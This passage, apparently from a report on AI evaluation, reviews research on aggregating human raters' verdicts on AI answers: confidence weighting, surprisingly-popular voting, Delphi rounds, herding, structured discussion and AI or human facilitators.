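The method in the last row is a relative of Dawid and Skene's that uses probabilities instead of yes-or-no votes. It did as well as individual calibration without using any known answers, and significantly better than the original yes-or-no version. The conditions were favourable, since the majority was right on most claims and every person had rated hundreds of them. If each rater judges only a few items, a developer can't estimate their individual habits. Stinson and colleagues found that a formula based on the overall spread of the ratings could reach about 83% in that situation, but it needed at least 100 claims with known answers and worked well only with many ratings per claim. With 25 or fewer ratings per claim, it had no significant advantage over simpler methods.

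Known answers are also needed to make the final percentages trustworthy. The participants were overconfident on average, and adding their log-odds made the combined verdicts far too confident, because people who draw on the same facts don't provide separate evidence. Averaging made the verdicts too cautious. A correction based on 100 claims with known answers largely fixed both problems on new claims. With a test set of that size, a developer could set a meaningful cut-off, such as "send everything below 80% to an expert".

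### When the confident rater is wrong

Two experiments on pairs of people help show when confidence is a useful guide. In *Optimally Interacting Minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) had pairs look for a faint visual target. Each person decided alone, and if the two disagreed, they talked and made a joint decision. Pairs with similar ability did better together than their better member did alone, which fits a model in which people tell each other how confident they are. When one member was much worse at the task, the pair did worse than the better member.

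In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) paired up answers that people had given separately, without discussion, and took the more confident person's answer from each pair. This worked well on items that most people got right. On items that most people got wrong, it picked the wrong answer more often than individuals did, because people were more confident in the popular answer whether or not it was correct.

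The two results are compatible. In the visual task, a clearer view of the target made people more accurate and more confident. On a misleading item, whatever leads people to the wrong answer can also make them confident in it. A fluent false explanation from an AI could have this effect on lay raters, and weighting votes by confidence would then strengthen the error. This is an inference, since neither experiment tested AI answers, but a developer can check it by comparing raters' confidence on the test items that most of them got wrong.

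### Answers that are more popular than expected

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a rule that can overturn a mistaken majority on a single item without any record of people's past accuracy. Each person votes and predicts how the others will vote. The verdict is the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets a larger share of the votes than people predicted on average.

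Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people know only that Philadelphia is a large, historic city and answer yes. Suppose 65 of 100 people vote yes and 35 vote no. The yes voters expect most people to agree with them, and predict 80% yes on average. The no voters know about Harrisburg but realise that many others don't, so they predict 70% yes. The average prediction is 0.65 × 80% + 0.35 × 70%, or 76.5% yes. Only 65% voted yes, so "no" is more popular than expected and wins. These shares are invented but close to the real ones. According to RetailWire, about a third of the MIT students in the study answered correctly, compared with a predicted 23%.

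An example with two possible worlds shows why this works. In the real world, Philadelphia isn't the capital and 60% of people say yes. In the other, it is the capital and 90% say yes. People know roughly how others would vote in each world but are unsure which one they live in, so their predictions fall between 60% and 90%, and the real share of 60% is lower than predicted. The same reasoning works whichever answer is true, because the true answer always has more support in the real world than in the other one.

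Confidence can't replace the predictions. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions on which ideal reasoners would give identical votes and confidence levels. On both, two-thirds vote yes with 67% confidence and one-third vote no with 83% confidence, but the correct answer is no to the first question and yes to the second. No rule that uses only votes and confidence can get both right. The predictions differ, however: on average, people predict an 81% yes vote on the first question and 42% on the second.

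Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items, including state capitals, trivia, photographs of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 items that also had confidence ratings, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote. The gain varied by subject, with errors falling by 48% on state capitals but only 14% on trivia. Thirty-nine paid online workers answered the trivia questions, and they are probably the closest match to a typical panel of AI raters. On 81% of those questions, the average prediction was between 40% and 60%, which left the rule little chance to change the verdict.

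### What the surprisingly popular rule needs

The mathematical guarantee assumes that people vote honestly, hold independent evidence and understand how that evidence would be distributed under each possible answer. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) notes that the original rule is for people who don't vote strategically. Raters who want a particular verdict could enter a false prediction to help it win. The guarantee also applies only as the crowd becomes very large, as *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) explains. On a panel of five, each vote changes an option's share by 20 percentage points. If the average prediction is 70% "right", the panel rejects the answer with three "right" votes and accepts it with four, so one careless vote can decide the outcome.

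The rule also depends on a minority who know something the majority doesn't. Suppose nobody in the Philadelphia example has heard of Harrisburg, and the 35 no voters are guessing. They have no reason to expect others to be misled, so they might predict 45% yes, while the yes voters predict 70%. The average prediction is then about 61%, which is below the actual 65%, so the rule picks yes, the same wrong answer as the majority. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the rule finds the answer that best fits the evidence people have, which can be wrong if that evidence is incomplete or misleading.

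A misinformed minority may lead the panel to reject a correct answer. Suppose an AI answer about a medicine is correct and 70% of raters accept it. The other 30% reject it because they have all read the same false article, which also told them that most people don't know the truth. They predict that 85% of raters will accept the answer, and the majority predicts 80%. The average prediction is 81.5% acceptance, which leaves 18.5% for rejection. Rejection actually gets 30%, so it is surprisingly popular and the panel throws out the correct answer. Votes and predictions alone don't show whether people who expect to be outnumbered are well informed, like those who knew about Harrisburg, or misinformed, like the minority here. A developer can find out by asking them for their reasons or by checking the answer with an expert.

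## Voting again after seeing how others voted

Instead of predicting how the others will vote, raters can see how they did vote and then vote again. In repeated voting, they exchange votes, estimates or short written reasons but don't converse. There are four steps:

1. Each rater votes privately, and may add a confidence figure or a sentence of explanation.
2. A coordinator sends everyone an anonymous summary, such as "three reject, two accept".
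3. Each rater privately keeps or changes their vote.
4. The panel repeats steps 2 and 3 until it meets a stopping rule that the developer set in advance.

Raters have to vote privately first, because they can't give an independent opinion once they have seen the summary. Simoiu and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,000 questions in which some participants saw the crowd's running answer before giving their own. That crowd did worse than one whose members saw no other answers. Crowds that saw only the three latest answers, or three of the most confident ones, did about as well as the crowd that saw none.

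The experiments below all studied human groups, and none involved AI answers.

### The Delphi method

The best-known form of repeated voting is the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, developed to collect forecasts from experts. A critical RAND report dates it to the late 1940s, while *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) dates it to the 1950s. Rowe and Wright list four defining features: anonymity, repeated rounds, controlled feedback between rounds, and a final result that is the mean or median of the last estimates.

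In the classic version, the experts first suggest which issues matter, and a facilitator turns these into a questionnaire. The experts then give numerical estimates, such as the year by which an event will happen. The facilitator sends back the median and the range that contains the middle half of the estimates, and may ask anyone outside that range to explain their figure anonymously. The rounds continue until the estimates settle. Anonymity lets people judge an argument without knowing who made it and change their minds without losing face.

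*The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed the experiments. Delphi was more accurate than a single round of separate estimates in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. It did better than ordinary meetings in five studies and worse in one, also with two ties, but had no consistent advantage over other structured procedures.

The 12 favourable studies are weaker evidence than the tally suggests. Only five reported significant gains over the rounds, and two of those may have used the same data. In five others, Delphi was better more often than not, or by a margin that could have been due to chance. The remaining two found gains only under conditions that matter for a panel of raters. In one, Delphi improved predictions of when an event would happen but not of whether it would happen, which is closer to what a rater judges. In the other, computing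 staff and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions from their own field but less accurate on other questions.

Rowe and Wright explain why people without knowledge may gain nothing from voting again. If nobody on a panel knows the diameter of Jupiter, everyone has good reason to move towards the group's average, but that average is itself only guesses. However, many of the experiments used students, so the favourable results don't come only from experts.

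Some of the gain may also come from reconsidering. In two studies, control groups that answered again without any feedback did at least as well as the Delphi groups. A developer who tests repeated voting should include such a group, because asking raters to reconsider takes less work than compiling summaries for them.

### The same panel with counts and with reasons

The covenant item shows why the content of the summary matters. Raters A and B correctly accepted the AI's answer with 95% and 70% confidence, but C, D and E, who were at most 60% confident, outvoted them.

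In the first run, raters see only the vote count. Suppose anyone who is at most 70% confident switches if most of the other four voted the other way. Three of the other four disagree with B, so B switches. C, D and E each have two raters who agree with them and two who disagree, so they don't switch. A is too confident to switch. The panel now rejects the correct answer by four to one, and another round would not change any votes.

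In the second run, raters also see short reasons. Rater A explains the difference between the two kinds of covenant and points out that this deed only forbids smaller lots. Suppose raters who are at most 70% confident switch if someone on the other side has explained the difference and nobody on their own side has. C, D and E all switch, and the panel accepts the answer unanimously.

| Rater | First vote | Second vote, counts only | Second vote, with reasons |
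|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| B | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| C | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| D | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| E | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| Verdict | Reject, 3–2 | Reject, 4–1 | Accept, 5–0 |

The second rule can also do harm. Suppose A writes only that a lawyer once mentioned a similar clause, while C writes that an affirmative covenant sets a standard owners must meet, such as a minimum lot size. C's explanation is false, but it is the only one given. B switches, and the panel again rejects the correct answer by four to one. Reasons help if raters can tell good ones from bad ones, which is easier when they can check them against the text in front of them.

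Rowe and Wright tested the effect of sharing reasons in an earlier experiment, published in 1996. Between rounds, some panelists received no feedback, some received averages, and some received other people's reasons without averages. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts less readily, but their changes tended to make them more accurate, and their accuracy improved most over the rounds. The other two groups made larger changes, which did not tend to be improvements. Rowe and Wright therefore recommend sending everyone's anonymous reasons along with the average. However, another experiment that supplied written arguments found that panels became less accurate on three of its four items.

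### Why second-round agreement is weaker evidence

People herd when they follow a popular answer instead of relying on their own information. Herding can make a panel look more certain without adding any knowledge.

Suppose five raters make independent errors on the first vote and each is right 60% of the time. After seeing the count, one member of any minority switches sides, so every 3–2 vote becomes 4–1 and every 4–1 vote becomes 5–0. The panel's accuracy stays at 68% because no verdict changes, but the share of unanimous votes rises from 9% to 42%. A 4–1 result is right 77% of the time in the first round but only 60% in the second, because every 4–1 result in the second round was 3–2 in the first. The accuracy of unanimous results drops from 88% to 79%.

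*The Crowd Classification Problem* (Becker, Guilbeault and Smith, 2021) tested this with 60 groups of 20 online workers. Each group got one question with two options, such as whether more or less than 60% of Americans think science and technology improve their lives. The workers, who were paid for accuracy, first answered privately. They then saw a list of the others' votes with a tally, and could revise their answer twice.

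The share of correct votes rose by an average of 9.3 percentage points in the 33 groups that began with a correct majority and fell by an average of 6.3 points in the 26 that began with a wrong majority. The remaining group began evenly split. Among the groups whose vote changed, every initially correct group improved and 81% of the initially wrong groups got worse. In one group, support for the wrong answer rose from 53% to 74%, though a few different people on the first vote could have produced the opposite majority.

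A pilot study with 450 people shows how this happens. Each person saw the votes of ten simulated participants. When most of those votes differed from their own, 30% of people switched, compared with 4% when most matched. Suppose 12 of 20 raters are wrong and eight are right. At those rates, on average, between two and three of the eight would join the majority and less than one of the 12 would leave it, so the number of correct votes would fall from eight to about six.

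People with the wrong answer were somewhat more willing to change their vote. In the main experiment, 21% of them did, compared with 13% of those who were right. This was not enough to correct most of the groups with a wrong majority, because the people who were right were still outnumbered.

The exception was a question about the stock-market value of Coca-Cola, on which three of the five groups that started out wrong improved. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith suggest that the extra time for revising let people look the figure up. If so, the improvement came from outside information, and a developer could get the same benefit by giving raters time and reference material before their first vote.

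### When seeing other people's estimates helps

Seeing other people's answers affects numerical estimates differently from votes, because people can move an estimate part of the way towards someone else's. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, studied 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12. They asked each group six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as the number of murders in 2006, and had everyone estimate each answer five times. Between rounds, the students saw the group's average on two questions, all 12 estimates on two others, and nothing on the remaining two. They earned money for estimates close to the truth, but not for agreeing with one another.

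When the students saw other people's estimates, their own converged. The error of the group's combined estimate did not fall significantly, yet the students became more confident than on questions where they saw no one else's estimates. The true value also tended to be nearer the edge of the group's range, so the range would have more easily misled an outsider who trusted it.

A formula that Lorenz and colleagues use explains how people can converge without the group improving:

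error of the average = average individual error − diversity

Errors are squared distances from the truth, and diversity is the variance of the estimates. Suppose the truth is 100 and two people estimate 60 and 120. Their average, 90, has a squared error of 100. The individual squared errors are 1,600 and 400, which average 1,000, and the variance is 900. If both people move to 90, the average individual error drops to 100 and the variance to zero. Both people are now more accurate, but the group's estimate is still 90.

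The average moves only if some people revise more than others. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) based their reply on this in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, where they showed that exchanging estimates improves the group's average when less accurate people revise more. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people estimate 90, 110 and 160, averaging 120. If the first two move a tenth of the way towards the average and the third moves halfway, the estimates become 93, 111 and 140, and the average improves to about 115. If the first two instead move halfway and the third a tenth, the average worsens to about 125.

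The improvement also depends on who can influence whom. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker et al., 2018) compared networks in which everyone was connected to the same number of people with networks in which one person had much more influence. Groups in the first type became more accurate. In the second type, according to the paper, the group's accuracy depends only on that of its most influential members. A developer who circulates a senior rater's verdict between rounds creates a network of the second type.

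The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. When Becker, Guilbeault and Smith reanalysed the Zurich data, they found that the average had moved closer to the truth in 72% of cases, compared with 68% in the 2017 experiment. This measure counts any improvement, however small, so it is a more lenient test than whether the typical error shrank significantly. In the Zurich experiment, a few enormous guesses also inflated the averages that students saw. The mean first estimate for murders was 838, when the true figure was 198. Most students had guessed too low, so an inflated average could pull them in the right direction by accident. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* offers a related explanation for conflicting results in this field: the effect of seeing others' estimates depends on how the first estimates are spread.

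### Better estimates can produce worse votes

Becker, Guilbeault and Smith show that having raters exchange numerical estimates before they vote can fail. Exchanging opinions tends to enlarge the initial majority, whether or not that majority is right, even while the average estimate improves. They call this the crowd classification problem.

Suppose an AI system correctly states that a 15-kilometre road tunnel is more than 10 kilometres long. Five raters each estimate the length and accept the statement if their estimate is above 10. They then see that the average estimate is 8. The most accurate rater keeps their estimate, and the other four move theirs halfway towards the average.

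| Rater | First estimate (km) | First vote | Second estimate (km) | Second vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 3 | Reject | 5.5 | Reject |
| G | 5 | Reject | 6.5 | Reject |
| H | 7 | Reject | 7.5 | Reject |
| I | 11 | Accept | 9.5 | Reject |
| J | 14 | Accept | 14 | Accept |
| Panel | Average 8.0 | Reject, 3–2 | Average 8.6 | Reject, 4–1 |

The average has moved closer to 15, reaching 8.6, but rater I has crossed the 10-kilometre line in the wrong direction, so the vote is now 4–1. Both the average and the vote still point to the wrong verdict. The average gives a developer more reason to doubt that verdict because it is now closer to the threshold, but the 4–1 vote may make the developer less doubtful.

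In the paper's model, the majority shrinks instead of growing if the threshold lies between the median of the first estimates and the average of the final ones. If J had guessed 40 kilometres instead of 14, the first average would have been 13.2. H would then have moved from 7 to 10.1, and the panel would have accepted the statement by three to two. J's wild guess would have led the panel to the correct verdict, but nobody on the panel could have known whether the guess was helping.

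To see how common each case is, the researchers reanalysed three earlier experiments with numerical estimates, including the Zurich experiment. For each question, they tested a range of possible thresholds and worked out how people would have voted before and after the exchange. About 21% of individual estimates fell in the gap where the majority should shrink, so a threshold picked at random from people's estimates would enlarge the majority about 79% of the time. The model correctly predicted between 76% and 84% of outcomes, depending on the experiment.

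In one case, people estimated the calories in a meal that contained 729. After the exchange, their average estimate improved from 435 to 466, but the share of estimates that implied the wrong answer to "Are there fewer than 600?" rose from 74% to 84%.

Becker, Guilbeault and Smith recommend averaging estimates instead of voting where possible, and keeping votes independent where a group has to vote. Averaging suits AI answers about costs, dates or doses, but a question about a covenant has no underlying quantity to estimate. Raters could exchange their probabilities that the AI is right, and the developer could average those. The experiments didn't test this, however, and the developer would still have to correct for the overconfidence that distorts such probabilities.

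### Which votes to keep and when to stop

For yes-or-no verdicts, a developer should keep the first-round votes and use them by default. If raters would see only vote counts between rounds, a second round isn't worth holding, since it mostly enlarges the first-round majority. When raters estimate a quantity instead, a later round's average is often better than the first round's, provided that everyone has equal influence and first gave a separate estimate.

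A second vote on a yes-or-no item is mainly worth using when raters can read each other's written reasons. Even then, the developer should use it only if it is more accurate than the first vote on test items with known answers. The comparison should also account for the raters' time. If five raters each need two minutes for the first vote and another minute to read the reasons and vote again, they spend 15 minutes in total, enough for seven raters to vote once. Items on which the verdict changes between rounds are good candidates for expert review, because one of the two verdicts must be wrong.

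To estimate how reliable a second-round majority is, a developer can count how often the panel was right on test items where, for example, a 3–2 vote became 5–0 after the raters exchanged reasons. The size of the majority shouldn't serve as a measure of confidence, however the raters reached it.

Many Delphi panels stop once agreement reaches a set level. *Automating AI Expert Consensus* (Bell and Longshore, 2025) gives 70–80% as a typical threshold. This is a poor rule for raters because they can reach the threshold by herding. The covenant panel that saw only counts would reach 80% agreement after one revision and stop with the wrong verdict.

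Rowe and Wright prefer to stop when responses become stable, even if people still disagree, and warn against adding rounds to force a consensus. They suggest three rounds are generally enough, though the evidence is thin. One study found accuracy rose until the third round and then fell, while another found gains up to the fourth. Panelists also tend to drop out after each round, and those who leave may be the busiest rather than the least accurate.

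A yes-or-no panel that exchanges reasons probably needs fewer rounds than that. Once everyone has read all the reasons, another round adds only the latest vote count, which encourages herding. A workable rule is to stop after the second vote unless someone has added a new reason, and to stop after the third in any case. The coordinator can also send only the reasons, without the vote counts, so that raters change their minds because of an argument.

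## Discussion with rules and discussion without them

Raters who exchange written reasons between votes can't question each other, so someone who reads that the two-acre clause "only forbids smaller lots" can't ask what that means. Discussion allows such questions, but it also lets raters sway each other by talking first, talking most or sounding sure. Rules for discussion are meant to limit these influences while still allowing questions. The evidence on whether such rules work comes from experiments in which people estimated quantities, chose between options, labelled sentences or checked social media posts. None of the experiments involved judging an AI system's answers.

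### The covenant panel with and without rules

Suppose the five raters on the covenant item join a group chat, and the developer asks only that they agree on a verdict. As in the earlier example, C speaks first and argues for a duty, D and E agree, and A keeps quiet. B had leaned the other way but gives in to three people who sound sure. The panel unanimously rejects a correct answer. The developer sees only the verdict, and can't tell that two raters initially thought the answer was correct, one of them with 95% confidence.

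The nominal group technique is a well-known structured alternative. The name refers to a group that is one in name only for part of the time, because its members begin by working alone. Organisations mostly use it to collect and rank ideas in meetings, but it adapts easily to a verdict:

1. Each rater privately writes down a verdict and a reason.
2. The raters take turns to give their reasons, and a coordinator lists them where everyone can see them. Nobody argues yet.
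3. The raters go through the list and ask about anything unclear or doubtful.
4. Each rater votes privately, and the majority decides.

On the covenant item, A's explanation now goes on the list whether or not A wants to argue. C might ask why a minimum lot size isn't a duty, and A could reply that an owner who never subdivides complies without doing anything. D and E can check this against the deed and change their votes without announcing it. The procedure resembles Delphi, except that the raters meet and can question each other directly.

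Each rule targets a different fault of free discussion, and none removes its fault completely.

| Rule | Fault it targets | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Private answer and reason first | Early anchoring: raters drift towards whatever the first speaker says | The AI's own explanation may already have anchored everyone |
| A turn for every rater | Unequal speaking: talkative raters fill the time | A shy rater may use the turn to say "no strong view" |
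| All reasons listed before any argument | Withheld information: raters keep back facts that don't fit the emerging view | Raters may hear a fact and give it too little weight |
| Private final vote | Pressure to agree: people in the minority give in | Raters may sincerely believe a bad argument |

### What a vote leaves out

A vote combines raters' conclusions but not the facts behind them. Suppose an AI system dates an old letter to the 1850s. All five raters know two facts that support this date, the handwriting and the type of paper. Each rater also knows one fact that the others don't, which points to a later date. If every fact counts equally, each rater sees two facts for the AI's answer and one against, so all five vote to accept it. But the panel as a whole knows two facts for the answer and five against, so it should reject it.

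Psychologists call this kind of task a hidden profile, because the facts that favour the right choice are scattered among the members. Weighting the votes doesn't help, since all five votes are the same. Discussion can help, even if the raters don't share everything. If two of them mention their contrary facts, the other three each know three facts against the answer, counting their own, and a private final vote goes at least three to two for rejection.

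*Deliberation and the wisdom of crowds*, a theoretical paper with simulations, lists three failures of voting that successful discussion reduces. The first is overcounting widespread evidence. In the vote on the letter, the letter's handwriting and paper influence all five votes, while each contrary fact influences only one. The second is neglecting inequality of evidence, because a rater who knows a great deal has the same vote as one who knows nothing. The third is neglecting facts that matter only in combination. For example, one rater may be able to read the name of a ship in the letter while another knows when that ship was launched, and neither has a reason to object until they talk.

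The same paper identifies four exceptions in which discussion makes the majority less reliable, always by making it overcount widespread evidence even more. In the letter example, this could happen if one rater knows a third fact in favour of the 1850s and is the only one who speaks. All five raters then have three facts for the answer and still only one against. The paper recommends discussion that is "participatory" and "neutral" but not necessarily "equal". For a panel, this suggests giving everyone a turn so that each rater's facts get onto the list, without expecting a rater who has nothing to add to fill the time.

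### Discussion compared with separate answers

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) reports the largest of the experiments, in which 5,180 people at a public event in Buenos Aires answered general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They first answered eight questions alone, with 20 seconds for each. They then formed groups of five and had one minute to agree on an answer to each of four of the questions, with no rules for how to discuss them. A sixth person wrote down the group's answer and stayed out of the discussion. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

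The main analysis used the 280 groups with complete data. The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49% less error than the average of the first answers from all 1,400 people in the 280 groups. Having a second chance to answer explains little of this reduction, because on questions that the groups didn't discuss, a second round of private answers reduced the error of the crowd's average by less than 3%.

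In the same experiment, one group's agreed answer was no more accurate than the average of five separate estimates, which matters to a developer with a single panel. Two groups did no better than ten separate people. The advantage appeared only when Navajas and colleagues averaged the answers of three or more groups. Estimates within each group moved closer together while the groups moved further apart, so combining groups restored some of the diversity that each had lost. Combining revised answers from people who had all been in different groups gave 26% less error, on average, than combining the same number of answers from whole groups.

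A developer with 20 raters and a question about a quantity would therefore probably do better with four separate discussions of five than with one discussion of 20. This is an inference, because the experiment didn't include a 20-person discussion. It also may not apply to "right" or "wrong" verdicts, which can't be averaged in the same way.

*Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment in which single groups did gain from discussion. In the first of its three studies, 500 people in 125 groups of four discussed similar questions in text chatrooms. The error, scaled to be comparable across questions, averaged 0.72 for the groups' agreed answers and 1.18 for the plain average of the same members' first estimates. These groups had five minutes per question instead of one, which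 may account for the difference from the earlier experiment, although they were also smaller and typed instead of talking. They had no rule about turns, yet all four members contributed about equally, whatever their accuracy or confidence, so free discussion does not always lead to unequal speaking.

A laboratory experiment at Stanford University comes closer to what a panel of raters does, because the participants judged whether written claims were true. Forty groups of three students and 124 students working alone each read ten social media posts about health, civics or science, drawn from a set in which half were false. The groups discussed each post and had to agree on a verdict, without voting privately before or after. For comparison, the researchers drew 1,000 random sets of three from the students who had worked alone and took the majority vote of each set.

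| Arrangement | All posts | False posts | True posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One student alone | 76.0% | 82.1% | 69.8% |
| Three students who discussed and agreed | 80.3% | 89.5% | 71.0% |
| Majority vote of three separate students | 83.8% | 90.1% | 77.5% |

The groups spotted more false posts than individuals did, but counting three separate votes worked at least as well. The 3.5-point gap between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even so, discussion brought no measurable benefit over counting votes, which takes less time and needs no scheduling. The groups did far better than a simulation that counted a set of three students as correct only if all three were right, but that simulation is very easy to beat because it treats every split vote as a failure.

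The conditions favoured voting because these students, working alone, were right about three-quarters of the time. On misleading items, discussion would have more errors to correct. The experiment also can't separate the effect of talking from the effect of having to agree, so the result might have been different if the students had cast a private final vote.

### What facilitators change

All the comparisons so far are between discussion and no discussion, so they can't show whether rules help. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) compared free discussion with three more structured versions, using a hidden profile task. The researchers recruited 1,475 people and formed 281 groups of five, some with a sixth person as facilitator. Each group had ten minutes in a text chat to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event.

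There were ten facts about each city. If each good fact counts as one point and each bad fact as minus one, Eldoron scored 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But each member saw only some of the facts, and in every member's set Myloria scored highest, with 3 points to Eldoron's 1 or 2. If the members had voted separately, they would probably have chosen Myloria almost every time.

The researchers assigned each group at random to one of four conditions. In the first, groups had no help. In the second, they saw a reminder before they started that people might have different information and should share it. In the third, an ordinary participant acted as facilitator. In the fourth, the facilitator was GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which posted a message every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it. Neither facilitator had any facts about the cities. The researchers told both to make sure everyone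 spoke and to keep track of pros and cons.

| Condition | Extra facts mentioned, compared with no help | Groups in which every member shared a fact | Groups that chose Eldoron |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | – | 39% | 31% |
| Reminder | 1.3 | 44% | 21% |
| Human facilitator | 0.4 | 47% | 30% |
| AI facilitator | 2.9 | 61% | 23% |

The AI facilitator clearly increased the amount of information shared, while the reminder and the human facilitators had no reliable effect. One likely reason is that the AI addressed particular members more often, in 68% of its messages compared with 25% of the human facilitators' messages. It drew more facts out of the quietest members, and the most active ones shared about as many as before.

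The extra facts did not lead to better decisions. The differences in the last column are small enough to be due to chance, and groups with the AI facilitator chose the best city slightly less often than groups with no help. With about 70 groups in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. A rough calculation from the percentages suggests that the AI facilitator's effect on the rate of correct choices was somewhere between a drop of 23 percentage points and a rise of 6. A large improvement is therefore unlikely, at least for a facilitator of this kind.

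Alsobay and colleagues also worked out what each group would have chosen if it had added up the points for the facts its members mentioned. Of the groups without help, 60% would have picked Eldoron, as would 63% of those with the AI facilitator. Many groups therefore chose wrongly despite having enough information in the chat. Facts about Myloria, the city everyone had favoured at the start, influenced the choice almost twice as strongly as facts about Eldoron.

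This matters for the nominal group technique, because listing reasons brings out information that raters might otherwise withhold but doesn't stop them from interpreting the list to fit their first impression. A coordinator could ask the panel to mark each reason as for, against or irrelevant before the final vote. Raters would then have to add up the reasons, which these groups seem not to have done. The experiment didn't test this step, and counting works badly if one reason is decisive, as A's explanation is on the covenant item.

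A facilitator can also change a group's verdict without improving it. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had groups of three divide a real donation budget among charities after a five-minute chat. In the larger of their two studies, 675 people held discussions without a facilitator and with two kinds of AI facilitator. Neither kind significantly increased agreement, but the facilitators shifted the share given to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants preferred having a facilitator, mainly because they felt it included everyone, although measures of who spoke showed no improvement in inclusion.

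There is no correct way to divide a donation, so Parisi and colleagues could not measure accuracy. Their results still give developers reason to avoid choosing a procedure based on how much raters like it, and to keep the facilitator from influencing the verdict. If the facilitator is an AI model and the item is another model's answer, even a slight bias in the facilitator's summaries could sway many panels in the same direction. A human coordinator who reads out the reasons word for word has less opportunity to sway a panel.

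Neither experiment tested the whole nominal group technique. The groups choosing a city gave no private answers before they talked, and the groups dividing a budget made private allocations before and after the chat in every condition. The direct comparisons therefore show the effects of facilitators and reminders, but not whether private votes make a discussion more accurate.

### Telling a group how to reason

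Some rules govern the content of a discussion instead of its order. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues noticed that their chatroom groups tended to reach agreement in one of two ways. Some exchanged their first estimates and combined them, for example by averaging them without the extremes. Others set the estimates aside and broke the problem into parts. Such a group might estimate the height of the Eiffel Tower by comparing it to a 100-storey building with storeys of about 3.5 metres, which gives 350 metres, 26 metres too high. The groups that relied more on breaking up the problem made smaller errors, although their members had been no more accurate to begin with.

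That pattern could have other causes, so the second study assigned the method at random. Sixty groups of four watched a short video before their discussion. Half learned to share and combine their estimates, and half learned to split the problem into smaller estimates. The groups taught to split the problem were more accurate on the study's main test, but the evidence is weak. The estimated effect was about a quarter of a standard deviation, with a 95% interval from slightly harmful (−0.09) to moderately helpful (0.61). In *The wisdom of deliberative crowds*, a generally admiring commentary on an earlier version of the paper, the psychologist Tom Stafford points out that 30 groups per condition are too few for a well-powered test.

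Both sets of groups had instructions, so the study can't show that either method beats free discussion. Pooling estimates might even have made groups do worse than they would have without instructions.

Everyone in the third study was told to split the problem into parts. Eighty people worked in groups of four, and another 80 worked alone, writing out their reasoning in an empty chatroom. Those who had worked in groups made more accurate final estimates. They also used more corrective phrases, such as "too much" or "too little", and greater use of these phrases was associated with smaller errors. In a group, several people seem to check each intermediate step, which a person working alone has to do unaided.

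Splitting a problem into parts could also help raters. On the covenant item, a coordinator might ask the panel to decide first whether the clause requires owners to do something or forbids something, and then which type of covenant matches. Lay raters can check each other's work on the first question because it needs only careful reading, but the second needs legal vocabulary, which splitting the problem doesn't give them. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues also note that their results come from numerical estimates and may not extend to questions with fixed options.

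### Workers who argue about labels

Companies that pay online workers to label data face almost the same problem as a developer with a panel of raters, and two research systems have tried to solve it with argument. In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) asked workers whether a sentence implied that a person had lived in a place. Under the guidelines, working somewhere didn't count as living there, but holding national office did, so a sentence that called Ian Khama the president of Botswana implied that he had lived there.

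In MicroTalk, each worker first answers alone. The system asks some workers to write down their reasoning, then shows these arguments to workers whose answers conflict with them, so that they can reconsider. The workers never meet, so this is closer to repeated voting with reasons than to a conversation. For the same money, MicroTalk labelled 84% of the items correctly, compared with 58% for a majority vote and 64% for a method that weights workers by their agreement with one another, so argument can evidently correct answers that voting gets wrong.

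Discussion can also make workers give up correct answers. In an early prototype, almost as many workers abandoned a correct answer because of a bad argument as corrected a wrong answer because of a good one. Drapeau and colleagues responded by selecting workers whose written explanations scored above a set level of complexity on a readability formula. This worked well in their test, but it would be a dangerous rule for judging AI answers, where complicated writing is easy to produce and often wrong.

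The timing of the arguments also seems to matter. In a preliminary trial, workers who saw an argument for each side before giving their first answer were no more likely to be right. This fits the rule that raters should commit to an answer before they hear anyone else's reasons.

*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) replaced the single stored argument with a live chat. It pairs two workers who gave different answers and lets them reply to each other for as long as they find it useful. On the same type of labelling task, the chat raised individual accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for one round of written argument. On a word-association task with many possible answers, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%. A stored argument is hardly usable on that task because it would have to refute every alternative, whereas a chat partner only has to address the other worker's answer.

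In this direct comparison of a tightly scripted exchange with a freer one, the freer one did better. The chat was still far from free discussion, because both workers had answered privately and passed a training course, only two people took part, and either could end the conversation. The result suggests that a developer should set rules for how people prepare, how many take part and how the discussion ends, but let participants ask follow-up questions. It provides little evidence about larger groups, where one person can dominate or a majority can wear down a minority.

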